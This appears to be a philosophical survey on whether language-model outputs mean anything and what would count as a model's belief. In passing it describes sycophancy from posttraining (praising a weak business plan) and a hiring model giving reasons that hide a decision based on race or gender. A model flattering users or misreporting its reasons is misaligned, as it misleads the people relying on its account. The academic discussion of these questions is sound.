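# Inferring what language models mean and believe from their outputs

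## From a sentence to a belief: the steps of the inference

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that generates text. Much of that text consists of claims, for example that two drugs interact, that a forecast is too optimistic, or that someone owes a friend an apology. When a person makes a claim, listeners normally take it as evidence of what the person believes. Philosophers, computer scientists and economists disagree about whether readers may treat a model's claims the same way.

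The question matters when people rely on a model's account of its own output. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, imagine a model that interviews job candidates, recommends one and gives reasons. The model might cite the candidate's experience when it actually based the recommendation on race or gender. The question also matters when people accuse a model of lying, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

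### How a model turns a prompt into text

A modern language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a numerical weight. The program splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers that passes through the layers. At each layer, the attention mechanism moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second computation updates each token's list separately. The lists the model computes along the way are called its activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt, while the activations change with the text.

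From the final list for the last token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given Herrmann and Levinstein's example prompt, "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability of coming next and "banana" a very low one. In sampling, software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A paragraph takes a hundred or more such draws, so a second run on the same prompt can produce different text.

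Millière and Buckner (2026) describe two stages of training in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does little else on request. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the answer or with four more quiz questions. In posttraining, developers train the network further on examples of good replies, and then on human rankings of its answers, to produce the assistant that the public uses. Herrmann and Levinstein note that posttraining also makes models better at telling users what they want to hear.

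A base model can continue a text in the voice of a physician or a Shakespearean villain. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) treat the helpful assistant as another such persona, a character with fairly stable traits, and say that posttraining has made it the default.

Some critics argue that because a model only predicts tokens, it cannot believe anything. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Herrmann and Levinstein draw an analogy with evolution, where natural selection favoured reproduction and humans came to track truths about the world as a by-product. This reply removes an objection to the claim that models have beliefs, but gives no positive reason to think that they do.

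### The four steps

Suppose that a model outputs a sentence, and let p stand for the claim. Anyone who wants to conclude that the model accepts p has to establish four things:

1. Production: the model produced this string of words.
2. Meaning: the string means p.
3. Acceptance: something accepts p.
4. Holder: the thing that accepts p is the model, or this conversation, or a persona.

The content of a sentence or an internal state is what it represents as being the case, or as being good or right. Acceptance is taking a content to be correct, rather than merely representing, quoting, supposing or performing it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system might represent an earthquake because it believes that one has happened or because it has an earthquake as a goal. An observer who knew only the content could not tell which.

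Belief is acceptance that is stable enough to guide inference and action across contexts. Chalmers remarks that a person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. He suggests that a network would store such standing beliefs in its weights and active judgements in its activations. Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs at all, partly because philosophers hold rival theories of belief.

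A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Next-token probabilities are probabilities of words, so they can't be read directly as credences. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 after "The capital of France is". The other 0.3 may be on "the" and "a", which could begin phrases such as "the city of Paris". In that case, the 0.3 reflects uncertainty about wording, not geography.

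### How each step can fail

A transcript can mislead readers about which sentences the model produced. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, write false statements into the model's side of a conversation, then challenge the model and record whether it defends them. A reader who saw only the transcript would attribute those statements to the model. Commercial services can also switch models in the middle of a conversation, so that the new model continues from text another model generated. Even a sentence that the model did generate may be one it had a low probability of generating.

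The step to meaning can fail in fiction. In a story about an invented kingdom whose main town is called Paris, the sentence "Paris is the capital" makes no claim about France. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that models cannot plausibly have them. If this is right, the inference fails at this step for every sentence a model produces.

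The hardest step is usually establishing that the model accepts what its sentence says. A model can quote an astronomer's sentence that the Sun orbits the Earth, or write "suppose that Lyon were the capital" to work out what would follow. In both cases the words keep their ordinary meaning, but nobody is vouching for them. If a user asks for a wrong answer to every geography question and the model outputs "The capital of France is Lyon", the output is, if anything, evidence that the model accepts that Lyon is not the capital, since reliably avoiding the right answer takes some grasp of what it is. Flattery is harder to spot than any of these. When a user shares a weak business plan and the model outputs "This plan is excellent", the conversation contains no quotation marks and no instruction to mislead, because the flattery comes from raters' preferences during training.

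Philosophers have long used Moore's paradox to study the difference between uttering words and vouching for them. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true, but no one can sensibly assert it. The standard explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what the first half conveyed. Someone who is only reading a sentence aloud does not present themselves as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models respond to this difference. They described a speaker, Robin, who says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", either as a sincere statement or just after a teacher has asked her to read the first half from a worksheet and add a comment. The models answered that her words made sense more often in the worksheet version, by an average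 of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were 6 and 15 points, respectively.

So the models distinguish assertion from recitation when they judge a human speaker, but this does not show that their own assertions follow the rule. Zheng and colleagues found signs that the models were applying a remembered fact about the paradox. The name "Moore" appeared in the reasoning of the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 more than 89% of the time.

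The last step, attributing the belief to a particular holder, can fail even when something does accept p. Sturgeon and colleagues consider a model that states that the Earth orbits the Sun but asserts the opposite when it plays Aristotle. The text would be the same whether the model is merely performing and nothing accepts the second claim, or the Aristotle persona accepts it and the model does not.

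Beckmann and Butlin survey the candidates for what holds a belief. One is the model itself, understood as a fixed set of weights, but it behaves so differently across contexts that some philosophers doubt whether any coherent set of beliefs fits it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California in turn, and each server handles many conversations at once. Chalmers favours the thread of a conversation, even if several models contribute to it. Beckmann and Butlin count each model's part in a conversation as a separate candidate, because a new model has to rebuild all the internal states from the transcript. They also add two options that tie the holder to a persona. The choice matters if, for example, a user uploads a forged document and the model relies on it for an hour, because the conversation may have accepted a falsehood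 that is gone when the next one begins.

### Bridges from meaning to acceptance

Suppose that an investigator has ruled out quotation, supposition, role-play and instructions to lie. It still does not follow from "the output means p" that anything accepts p. Some further premise has to license the step, and a premise of that kind is a bridge. Five are in common use:

- Sincerity: a plain assertion, outside any quotation or performance, expresses acceptance of what it asserts.
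- Consistency: a system that gives the same verdict on p under rewording, negation and changes of setting accepts p.
- Prediction of decisions: a system accepts p to a given degree if that one number, which an observer infers from some of its responses, predicts its other answers and choices. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, build their experiments on this idea.
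- An internal marker of truth: a system accepts p if it tags p as true in its activations and uses the tag to work out what to output.
- Resistance to intervention: a system accepts p if p survives challenges and goes on shaping its answers to related questions.

Investigators can combine these bridges. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that an internal marker be accurate on easy questions, coherent across logically related sentences, uniform across subjects and used by the model. They want all four because each is too weak alone. For example, a marker of what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as a marker of truth. Which bridges investigators find persuasive also depends on their theory of belief. Someone who holds that beliefs are whatever best predicts behaviour can do without a marker in the activations.

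### Evaluative claims and contested claims

An evaluative claim is a claim that something is good, bad, right or wrong, or that someone ought to do it. A non-evaluative claim is about how things are, were or will be. People often run this distinction together with another, between claims that informed people dispute and claims that they regard as settled. The two cut across each other:

| | Settled | Contested |
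|---|---|---|
| Non-evaluative | Paris is the capital of France. | Climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. |
| Evaluative | Gratuitous torture is wrong. | Eating meat is wrong. |

The recession forecast contains no value judgement. It is hard to use in a test because nobody yet knows the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude such claims from tests of accuracy for that reason, along with claims about string theory and free will. Hardly anyone disputes the sentence about torture, so any special problem it poses does not come from disagreement.

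Reports of moral opinion are non-evaluative. For example, "most people think torture is wrong" is a claim about people, which a survey could check. Other claims are evaluative only on some readings of a word. Herrmann and Levinstein's list of unsettled claims includes one that most people won't benefit from multivitamins. This claim is non-evaluative if "benefit" means living longer, but evaluative if it means being better off.

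### Two sentences through the four steps

"Paris is the capital of France" and "It is wrong to break a promise for convenience" make a useful pair because both are close to settled, so differences between them should come from the evaluative word "wrong" rather than from controversy.

The two need the same evidence for production: the full prompt, a record of which tokens the model generated and which someone else supplied, and enough repeated samples to show that the sentence was not a fluke.

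To establish what the Paris sentence means, we need evidence that "Paris" refers to the French city, which would come from the surrounding text and from how the model uses the name elsewhere. Even this is open to philosophical challenge. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that generates almost the same sentence has said anything. For the promise sentence, we need the same kind of evidence about "promise", and we also need to know whether "wrong" means immoral, imprudent or merely against the rules. Contrasting cases would help. If the model's verdict reverses when the promise-breaker is certain to suffer no loss, then "wrong" meant "imprudent".

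Several kinds of evidence could suggest that something accepts the Paris sentence. Its answers should stay consistent when the question is asked in French or negated, and after a user objects. Its decisions should also fit those answers when nobody has mentioned capitals. For example, a model planning a visit to the French government should book a hotel in Paris. If the activations contain a marker that the sentence is true, changing the marker should change the booking.

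The tests of consistency and resistance apply to the promise sentence with little change, but decisions are harder to use as a test. Suppose a user wants help cancelling dinner with a friend because staying in is easier. A model that drafts the excuse might still believe the act is wrong, since people sometimes accept that an act is wrong and do it anyway. A model that objects might do so only because training rewarded objections. To use such decisions as evidence, an investigator would need a premise about how moral judgement connects with motivation, and philosophers disagree about that connection.

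An internal marker would also have to distinguish "breaking the promise is wrong" from "people regard it as wrong". The Paris sentence has the same ambiguity, because it is both true and widely believed. For factual sentences like that one, a researcher can use popular misconceptions, where reference works show that common opinion is false, and check whether the marker matches the opinion or the fact. The same test for the promise sentence would require moral claims on which common opinion is mistaken, and an agreed way of knowing that it is.

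To identify the holder, the investigator changes the conversation, the persona and the model one at a time. If the evidence of acceptance for the Paris sentence persists across new conversations and personas, the model is the natural candidate. If disapproval of promise-breaking appears in the assistant and vanishes when the same model plays a con man, the persona looks more likely. But if the con man's lines were only a performance, the investigator has to ask again which sentences were accepted.

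## Philosophical arguments on whether model outputs have meaning

Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" means anything when a language model produces it, even though anyone who reads English can understand it. If the sentence is meaningless, it is neither true nor false. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, consider a model that outputs "Peano taught in Bologna". If the name doesn't refer to Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician, then readers who call the sentence false are only assessing their own interpretation of it.

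### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from two premises:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and other attitudes, such as beliefs about what words mean.
2. Language models do not have those attitudes.

It follows that the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye first support the first premise with an example of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else sees that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners' interpretation was more natural and would have made the sentence true. The same goes for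 words whose meaning shifts with context. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who measures 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

A critic could accept all this and still say that a model's unambiguous sentences have meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves. Infinitely many possible languages could give meaning to the same marks, so something has to determine which language a speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and they hold that the speaker's intention determines which meaning it has.

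Hattiangadi and Schoubye require much less of speakers than the philosopher Paul Grice did, and a toddler could meet their condition. Grice held that speakers mean something by intending an audience to respond partly because it recognises that very intention. Leighton objects that this asks too much of ordinary speakers. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie has no such elaborate plan. The attitudes Hattiangadi and Schoubye require are implicit, and a person may be unable to put them into words. For example, Sita has two concepts linked to the word "bat", and her implicit intention to talk about the animal is just the fact that a thought containing the animal concept led her to speak.

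They give several reasons, of varying strength, for thinking that models can't meet it. Tokens are frequent strings of characters, which often don't match units of meaning. A model assigns the letters "bat" the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever sense is intended. Networks of the same design also process proteins and brain scans, and nothing in the vectors indicates which kind of data they encode. Models are trained to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs would be about which tokens follow which. Finally, random sampling can produce inconsistent answers to the same question.

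Grindrod explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that the point about vectors holds only at the start of the computation, before attention brings in the surrounding text. After that, a model can represent "bat" differently in a passage about caves and in one about cricket. The point about training is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, and Grindrod cites evidence against it. Tenney and colleagues found that the model BERT encodes which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, although nothing in its training text marks this. Readers need this information to interpret pronouns. The randomness disappears if the software always picks the most probable token.

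Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make a more general point that these replies don't answer. Even if a model has separate vectors for the two kinds of bat, something has to make those vectors about bats, since any set of vectors can be interpreted in many ways. This is a real problem, but a similar one arises for patterns of firing neurons. To exclude models, they need to identify something that Sita's concepts have and a model's vectors lack. They describe implicit beliefs as involving internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with those things' properties. Whether a model contains such units is at least partly an empirical question.

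### Can a community or a conceptual role supply the meaning?

Semantic externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. In Saul Kripke's account of names, a chain of uses connects today's speakers to the occasion when someone first named the person. Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). In their main example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell it, Lucy first hears of Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats this to her teacher. Kurt Gödel proved it, so she has said something false about Peano. She therefore referred to Peano, although her only belief about him is mistaken.

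Mandelkern and Linzen think that the name "Peano" refers to Peano when a model outputs it, because the model learned from text in which people used the name to refer to him. They contrast this with ants whose trail happens to spell out a sentence containing "Peano", since no history of use connects the trail to him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Kripke himself required a person borrowing a name to intend to use it for whomever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this reply, and say that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They see no clear argument that models can or can't have this intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that a general intention wouldn't determine which sense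 of "bat" is meant, and that models can't have even implicit intentions. The second claim repeats their second premise, so it won't persuade an externalist who doubts that premise.

Cappelen and Dever, two other externalists, explain reference without appealing to intentions. They propose that a name used by a system refers to the dominant causal source of the information the system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of the information a model associates with the name, then on this theory, a model that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer. This is a good objection to any theory that gives a name the same referent in all of a model's outputs. A causal theorist could instead trace the name in the customer's conversation to his records, which presumably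 supplied it.

The internalist reply to the meaninglessness argument relies on conceptual role semantics, which holds that a word's meaning depends on the role its associated concept plays in the system's reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill argue that models capture many such relations among words, and so can produce meaningful text without contact with the things the words are about. The approach works most naturally for logical words. On this view, meaning conjunction by "and" is being disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B".

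Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that models follow these rules, but deny that this gives "and" a meaning. An electronic AND-gate has the same structure, since its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, but the 1s may stand for true sentences or just for high voltage. The rules describe conjunction only if A and B already express propositions, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think they have shown that a model's sentences do not. This reply therefore also depends on their main argument. A defender of conceptual roles could respond that a gate has only one simple role to interpret, whereas a model relates "and" to thousands of other words, which would rule out many of the alternative interpretations.

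### Why meaningless text would be useful

People learn things from chatbots every day, which would be odd if the outputs meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this through what they call ersatz meaning. If Sita saw an ant trail that spelled "A bat is stuck in the window", she would automatically read it as English, in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written it. Users do the same when they ask a model whether any mammals can fly and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." They take "bat" to mean the animal because that reading makes the output relevant and more likely to teach them something. Reading it as sports equipment would be a poor choice but not strictly a misunderstanding, because on this account the output has no meaning to understand. The outputs would not count as testimony either, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open how people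 gain knowledge from them.

This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why that interpretation is so often true. Someone who pretended that ant trails were English would learn very little from them. Readers presumably learn more from model outputs because models learned from text in which people were trying to say true things to one another. On the rival view, this history gives the outputs a meaning of their own.

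### Inheriting meaning from a public language

Grindrod separates the question of how mental states come to be about things from the question of how words do. He doubts that pretraining gives a model meaningful mental states. A network trained on an elaborate artificial language whose expressions stood for nothing would presumably predict its tokens just as well. But words already belong to a language before any speaker uses them, so he turns to theories of linguistic meaning and applies two of them to models.

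Gareth Evans thought that every name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers of the practice deal with that thing directly, can recognise it, and add to the information. Consumers only store and use what the producers supply. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", yet we all use it to refer to him. Grindrod argues that models are consumers of every name. In his view, they store the associated information, which he infers from their flexible answers to questions, but they depend on people to maintain the link between names and things. Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod drops that requirement, so he needs another way to settle which practice an ambiguous name belongs to, and he suggests that later parts of the discourse might settle it.

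The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, explains the meaning of linguistic devices by what they have done for speakers and hearers in the past. People keep reproducing a device because it produces a response that benefits both sides. Declarative sentences, for example, serve to give hearers true beliefs by corresponding to possible states of affairs. A particular sentence gets its meaning from this lineage, whatever is going on in its producer's mind. If ants trace a word in the sand, their trail is not part of the lineage, because the word's function does not help explain the trail. Grindrod argues that a model's output is part of the lineage, because pretraining makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use each word. He admits that this works quite differently from the human case.

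Words such as "that", "here" and "now" remain difficult for this approach. Even theories that interpret them without appealing to the speaker's intentions tend to rely on gestures, tone of voice or what stands out in the surroundings, and Grindrod concedes that models have little access to these. Baggio and Murphy accept the externalist's conclusion for names and perhaps for words like "water", but they ask what location a model has for "here" to refer to. They also doubt that the history of a word like "democracy" leads back to an object in the world. It is at least as hard to say where a chain of uses for "wrong" would end.

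### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, technologies that pass on what people already know. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop this comparison into bibliotechnism, the view that models transmit existing knowledge and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic meaning, which only beings with such attitudes can give to words, from derivative meaning, which words inherit. For example, if a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although no one meant to copy it.

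Models also write sentences that appear nowhere in their training data, so bibliotechnists need to explain how a new sentence can inherit a meaning. Lederman and Mahowald work toward an answer by considering simpler programs. One draws single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the words happen to form a sentence, the sentence as a whole means no more than sand that the wind has blown into letters. A second program takes an existing sentence and swaps the names in it. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. The structure of this sentence is not accidental, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of its input.

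Grammar generally isn't enough to make a string of words meaningful, since some grammatical strings are nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald therefore appeal to intelligibility. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly produce intelligible text, but they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So the words in a model's output get their meanings from the training data, and the model's sensitivity to intelligibility leads it to combine them into meaningful sentences.

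Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but only because copying preserves what the author intended. They argue that defining intelligibility in terms of what a reader can "understand" leads to a dilemma. If understanding requires only that a reader can interpret the string somehow, then intelligible outputs have only ersatz meaning. If it requires the reader's interpretation to match the producer's, then no output is intelligible, because the model has no interpretation to match. They also imagine a community that speaks English*, which has English grammar but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility.

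That conclusion doesn't follow. The thought experiment changes what the sentences mean without turning them into gibberish, since speakers of English* can understand them perfectly well. An externalist would also expect the two models to produce identical strings with different meanings, because the strings have different histories. The dilemma is the stronger objection, though its second half again assumes that meaning depends on the producer's intentions.

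### New names for new things

After defending bibliotechnism, Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for it. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state some facts about them. It invented the name "Marion Starlight" for someone who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. But if the model did the task as asked, no one in its training data had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so the name can't have inherited that reference from the data.

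In a second example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and uses those names to describe the picture. The parts did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald do not report testing this task, but they argue from related experiments that models can do it.

Human intentions might explain how a model's words refer to things. Some philosophers think that training on human feedback connects a model's words to the world, but models without such training also produce apparently meaningful text. The developers' intentions might supply the reference, much as a thermometer's maker intends its readings to report temperatures no one has yet thought about. Yet if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure the probabilities of sentences, it would be strange if only the first team's model produced names that refer.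 The user's intentions can't be essential either, because a random process could generate the same prompt.

Lederman and Mahowald find readers the most promising source of meaning. As they describe it, Cappelen and Dever's theory assigns a text the meaning that would give its interpreters the most knowledge. But suppose a species of frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and the croak sounded like the English word "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from the croak, but it would not be an English word. A theory broad enough to cover Marion Starlight seems to cover the croak as well.

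If models have attitudes such as intentions, a standard theory can explain how the names they coin refer. On this theory, people introduce a name by intending to use it for something, and a model with intentions could do the same. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat novel reference as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for interpretationists, who hold that a system has whatever attitudes explain its behaviour well. Bibliotechnists can instead say that most of a model's text has meaning but that its newly coined names do not refer, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this view.

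The evidence is fairly weak, because the clues about Marion Starlight don't show that the model had settled on Robespierre when it produced the name. A model generates text one token at a time, so the clues could have come to fit him only as they accumulated, and readers would identify him either way. The picture example avoids this problem because the drawing comes before the name. A bibliotechnist might reply that a phrase such as "the tower on the left" has inherited meaning and fixes what the new name refers to. They would then have to explain how a name can be introduced without anyone intending to introduce it. Lederman and Mahowald point to a few attempts at such a theory, which would depart from the standard one.

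### Five positions, and a sixth

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts positions in the debate by the kinds of semantics they attribute to models. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, such as "she bought a car" implying "she bought a vehicle". Referential semantics concerns relations between text and the world. He finds five positions in the literature and defends a sixth. He doesn't list Hattiangadi and Schoubye or Grindrod as supporters of any position, but the first and fourth rows fit them most closely.

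| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Hattiangadi and Schoubye |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, from internal structure | Søgaard's earlier work |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, from chains of use | Mandelkern and Linzen; Cappelen and Dever; Lederman and Mahowald; Grindrod |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, from human feedback | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
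| 6 | Yes | Yes, from both internal structure and chains of use | Søgaard |

Søgaard suspects that people in the first row belong in the second, because models are too small to have memorised all the inferences they get right. Some of them would disagree. *Why machines do not understand* (2023), a reply to Søgaard's earlier work, rejects the distinction between inferential and referential semantics and treats everything models learn as patterns of syntax. Hattiangadi and Schoubye resist the move because they think even correct inferences lack meaning without the right intentions.

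His main argument for the third position over the second comes from translation. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the vector spaces of two languages, without giving the software any example translations. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax and inferential relations. From this he concludes only that models have "weak" referential semantics, meaning a connection to some other representation of the world. The evidence may not support even that conclusion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that different models can have similar internal geometries without being sensitive to the same property of their input.

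Søgaard argues against the fifth position by imagining a pretrained model so good that training on feedback changes none of its weights. The model would be identical before and after this training, but on the fifth position it would have referential semantics only afterwards. This is awkward for Coelho Mollo and Millière, though people who tie meaning to history already accept that identical objects can differ in meaning, as with the ants' trail and a written sentence. Søgaard's own combined view allows words to get their reference in different ways. Colour words may depend mainly on internal structure, and proper names on chains of use.

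### Meaning something without accepting it

Søgaard asks whether models have semantic understanding, whereas Lederman and Mahowald argue only that the words models produce have derivative meaning. The difference matters for claims about belief, because a system can produce a meaningful sentence without accepting it. A photocopy of an atlas contains the meaningful and true sentence "Paris is the capital of France", but the photocopier doesn't accept it. A model's output can likewise have content even when it is a wrong answer that the user requested. Showing that an output has derivative meaning therefore doesn't show whether the model accepts the claim or is quoting or performing it.

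Hattiangadi and Schoubye see a closer connection between meaning and attitudes. On their view, showing that a model's sentence has literal meaning would also show that the model intends to express something and has beliefs about what its words mean. But the model could have these attitudes without believing the sentence, as liars do, since a lie must mean something to deceive. Likewise, a model could intend to refer to Robespierre by a new name, "Marion Starlight", and still reject every sentence it then produces about him.

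Leighton draws a related distinction between responding to the norms of a conversation and owning one's claims. A model responds to norms when it withdraws an answer after a correction. To own a claim, the model would have to treat it as a commitment that others could hold the model accountable for. Leighton argues that models can take part in linguistic practice without owning their claims.

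## Philosophical arguments on what would count as a model's belief

A photocopier can reproduce a true sentence without believing it, and theories of belief differ over what it lacks. They therefore differ over what else must be true for a model to accept p when its output means p. Some philosophers point to behaviour, others to internal states, and many to both.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

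Interpretationists hold that a system's behaviour determines whether it has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald say, roughly, that on this view a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it has them and is rational. People meet this condition and apples don't. An interpreter has to attribute these attitudes together, because opening an umbrella suggests a belief that it is raining only in someone who wants to stay dry.

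Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has a meeting at the French finance ministry on Tuesday. The chatbot looks up trains to Paris, suggests a hotel near the ministry and warns her about a strike on the Métro. The hypothesis that it believes the ministry is in Paris and wants to help her get there explains all three outputs. It also predicts what the chatbot would do in other circumstances, such as looking up trains to Lyon if she said the meeting had moved there. Someone with the model's weights could in principle calculate each output, but Lederman and Mahowald point out that attributing attitudes is a more efficient way to predict them.

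An interpreter would have evidence for attributing a set of attitudes to the chatbot if those attitudes kept predicting its behaviour in situations the interpreter had not used to infer them. The attribution would fail if the interpreter had to add a new belief for every rewording of the question, or if a simpler hypothesis predicted the behaviour equally well. For example, the chatbot might plan a trip to whichever city the conversation last mentioned. The user could test this by mentioning that her sister lives in Nice and seeing whether the chatbot then plans a trip there.

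A critic can accept that attributing beliefs to a chatbot predicts its behavior well but deny that this is enough for it to have beliefs. We could also interpret a thermometer as believing that the room is at 20 degrees and wanting to report it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) therefore distinguishes pure interpretationism, which holds that anything interpretable as a believer is one, from supplemented versions that add conditions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for example, requires that attributing beliefs to a system explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would. The thermometer fails this test because its physics already explains its readings. A chatbot plausibly passes, because knowing that its makers designed it to predict tokens gives us little idea which hotel it will suggest.

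The paper concludes that AI agents built on language models have beliefs and desires according to all viable interpretationist theories and all viable theories that identify beliefs with certain dispositions. An opponent can accept this conclusion and reject those theories because of it. More successful predictions by the chatbot's interpreter wouldn't resolve that disagreement, because both sides already agree about how the chatbot behaves.

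### Belief* and quasi-belief

Two philosophers have introduced terms that let researchers use behavioural evidence without first resolving this dispute. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel argues that beliefs depend only on readily observed facts about a system, not on its deeper architecture. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain produces her sociable behaviour, but being an extravert means having that pattern of behaviour and feeling, so a being with a very different brain could have the same trait.

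Schwitzgebel counts conscious experience as part of this surface. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so and to avoid wearing them, and also to feel revolted at the sight of them. On his view, then, we can't tell whether a language model fully believes anything until we know whether it is conscious, and he expects experts to disagree about that for a long time. He therefore defines belief*, which leaves conscious experience out. A language model might have the belief* that p if, among other things:

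- it would consistently output p, or text with a similar content, when someone asks about p directly;
- it would frequently output text that fits p when p bears on some other question.

One of his examples is the belief* that cobalt is two elements to the right of manganese in the periodic table. An investigator could ask a model about this directly, then ask which element lies between the two. If the model recited the first fact but could not work out that iron lies between them, the case for attributing the belief* to it would be weaker.

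Dispositions of this kind hold only when nothing interferes. A person who finds dungarees hideous may praise them to a friend who has just bought a pair. Similarly, a model that gives a wrong answer because the user requested one may still have a belief* about the right answer. But investigators need to decide in advance which circumstances count as interference, because if they can excuse any output that doesn't fit afterwards, no output could show that a model lacks a belief*.

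Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly says that a system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to introduce a new term. He remarks that most philosophers do not think passing such a test is enough for belief. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has the quasi-belief that the apartment has a certain layout.

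In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, the software engineer Ben Congdon (2025) says he thinks quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to attribute. ELIZA, a very basic chatbot from the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet the difference between ELIZA and a modern model seems to him to be more than one of degree. He also objects that a single instruction to play a villain instantly inverts a model's quasi-beliefs. He thinks a state that depends so much on context is better described as a prediction about the text than as a psychological state.

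Whether the quasi-beliefs invert depends on how we interpret the villain's lines. A human actor's lines also change when a play begins. Suppose that a model playing a poisoner writes "The wine is perfectly safe" and then has him avoid drinking it. The best interpretation of both lines together is that the character believes the wine is dangerous, and it attributes no belief about real wine to the model. Congdon's objection is stronger when answers change and role-play doesn't explain why. Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict varies with the prompt may be making different judgements at different times, while a stable wrong answer suggests a false belief. A model may therefore have no standing quasi-belief on many questions.

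### Internal representations and dispositions to act

Representationalists hold that to believe that p, a system needs an internal state that has the content p and plays the role of a belief, so behaviour alone is not enough. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the question into whether models have internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act.

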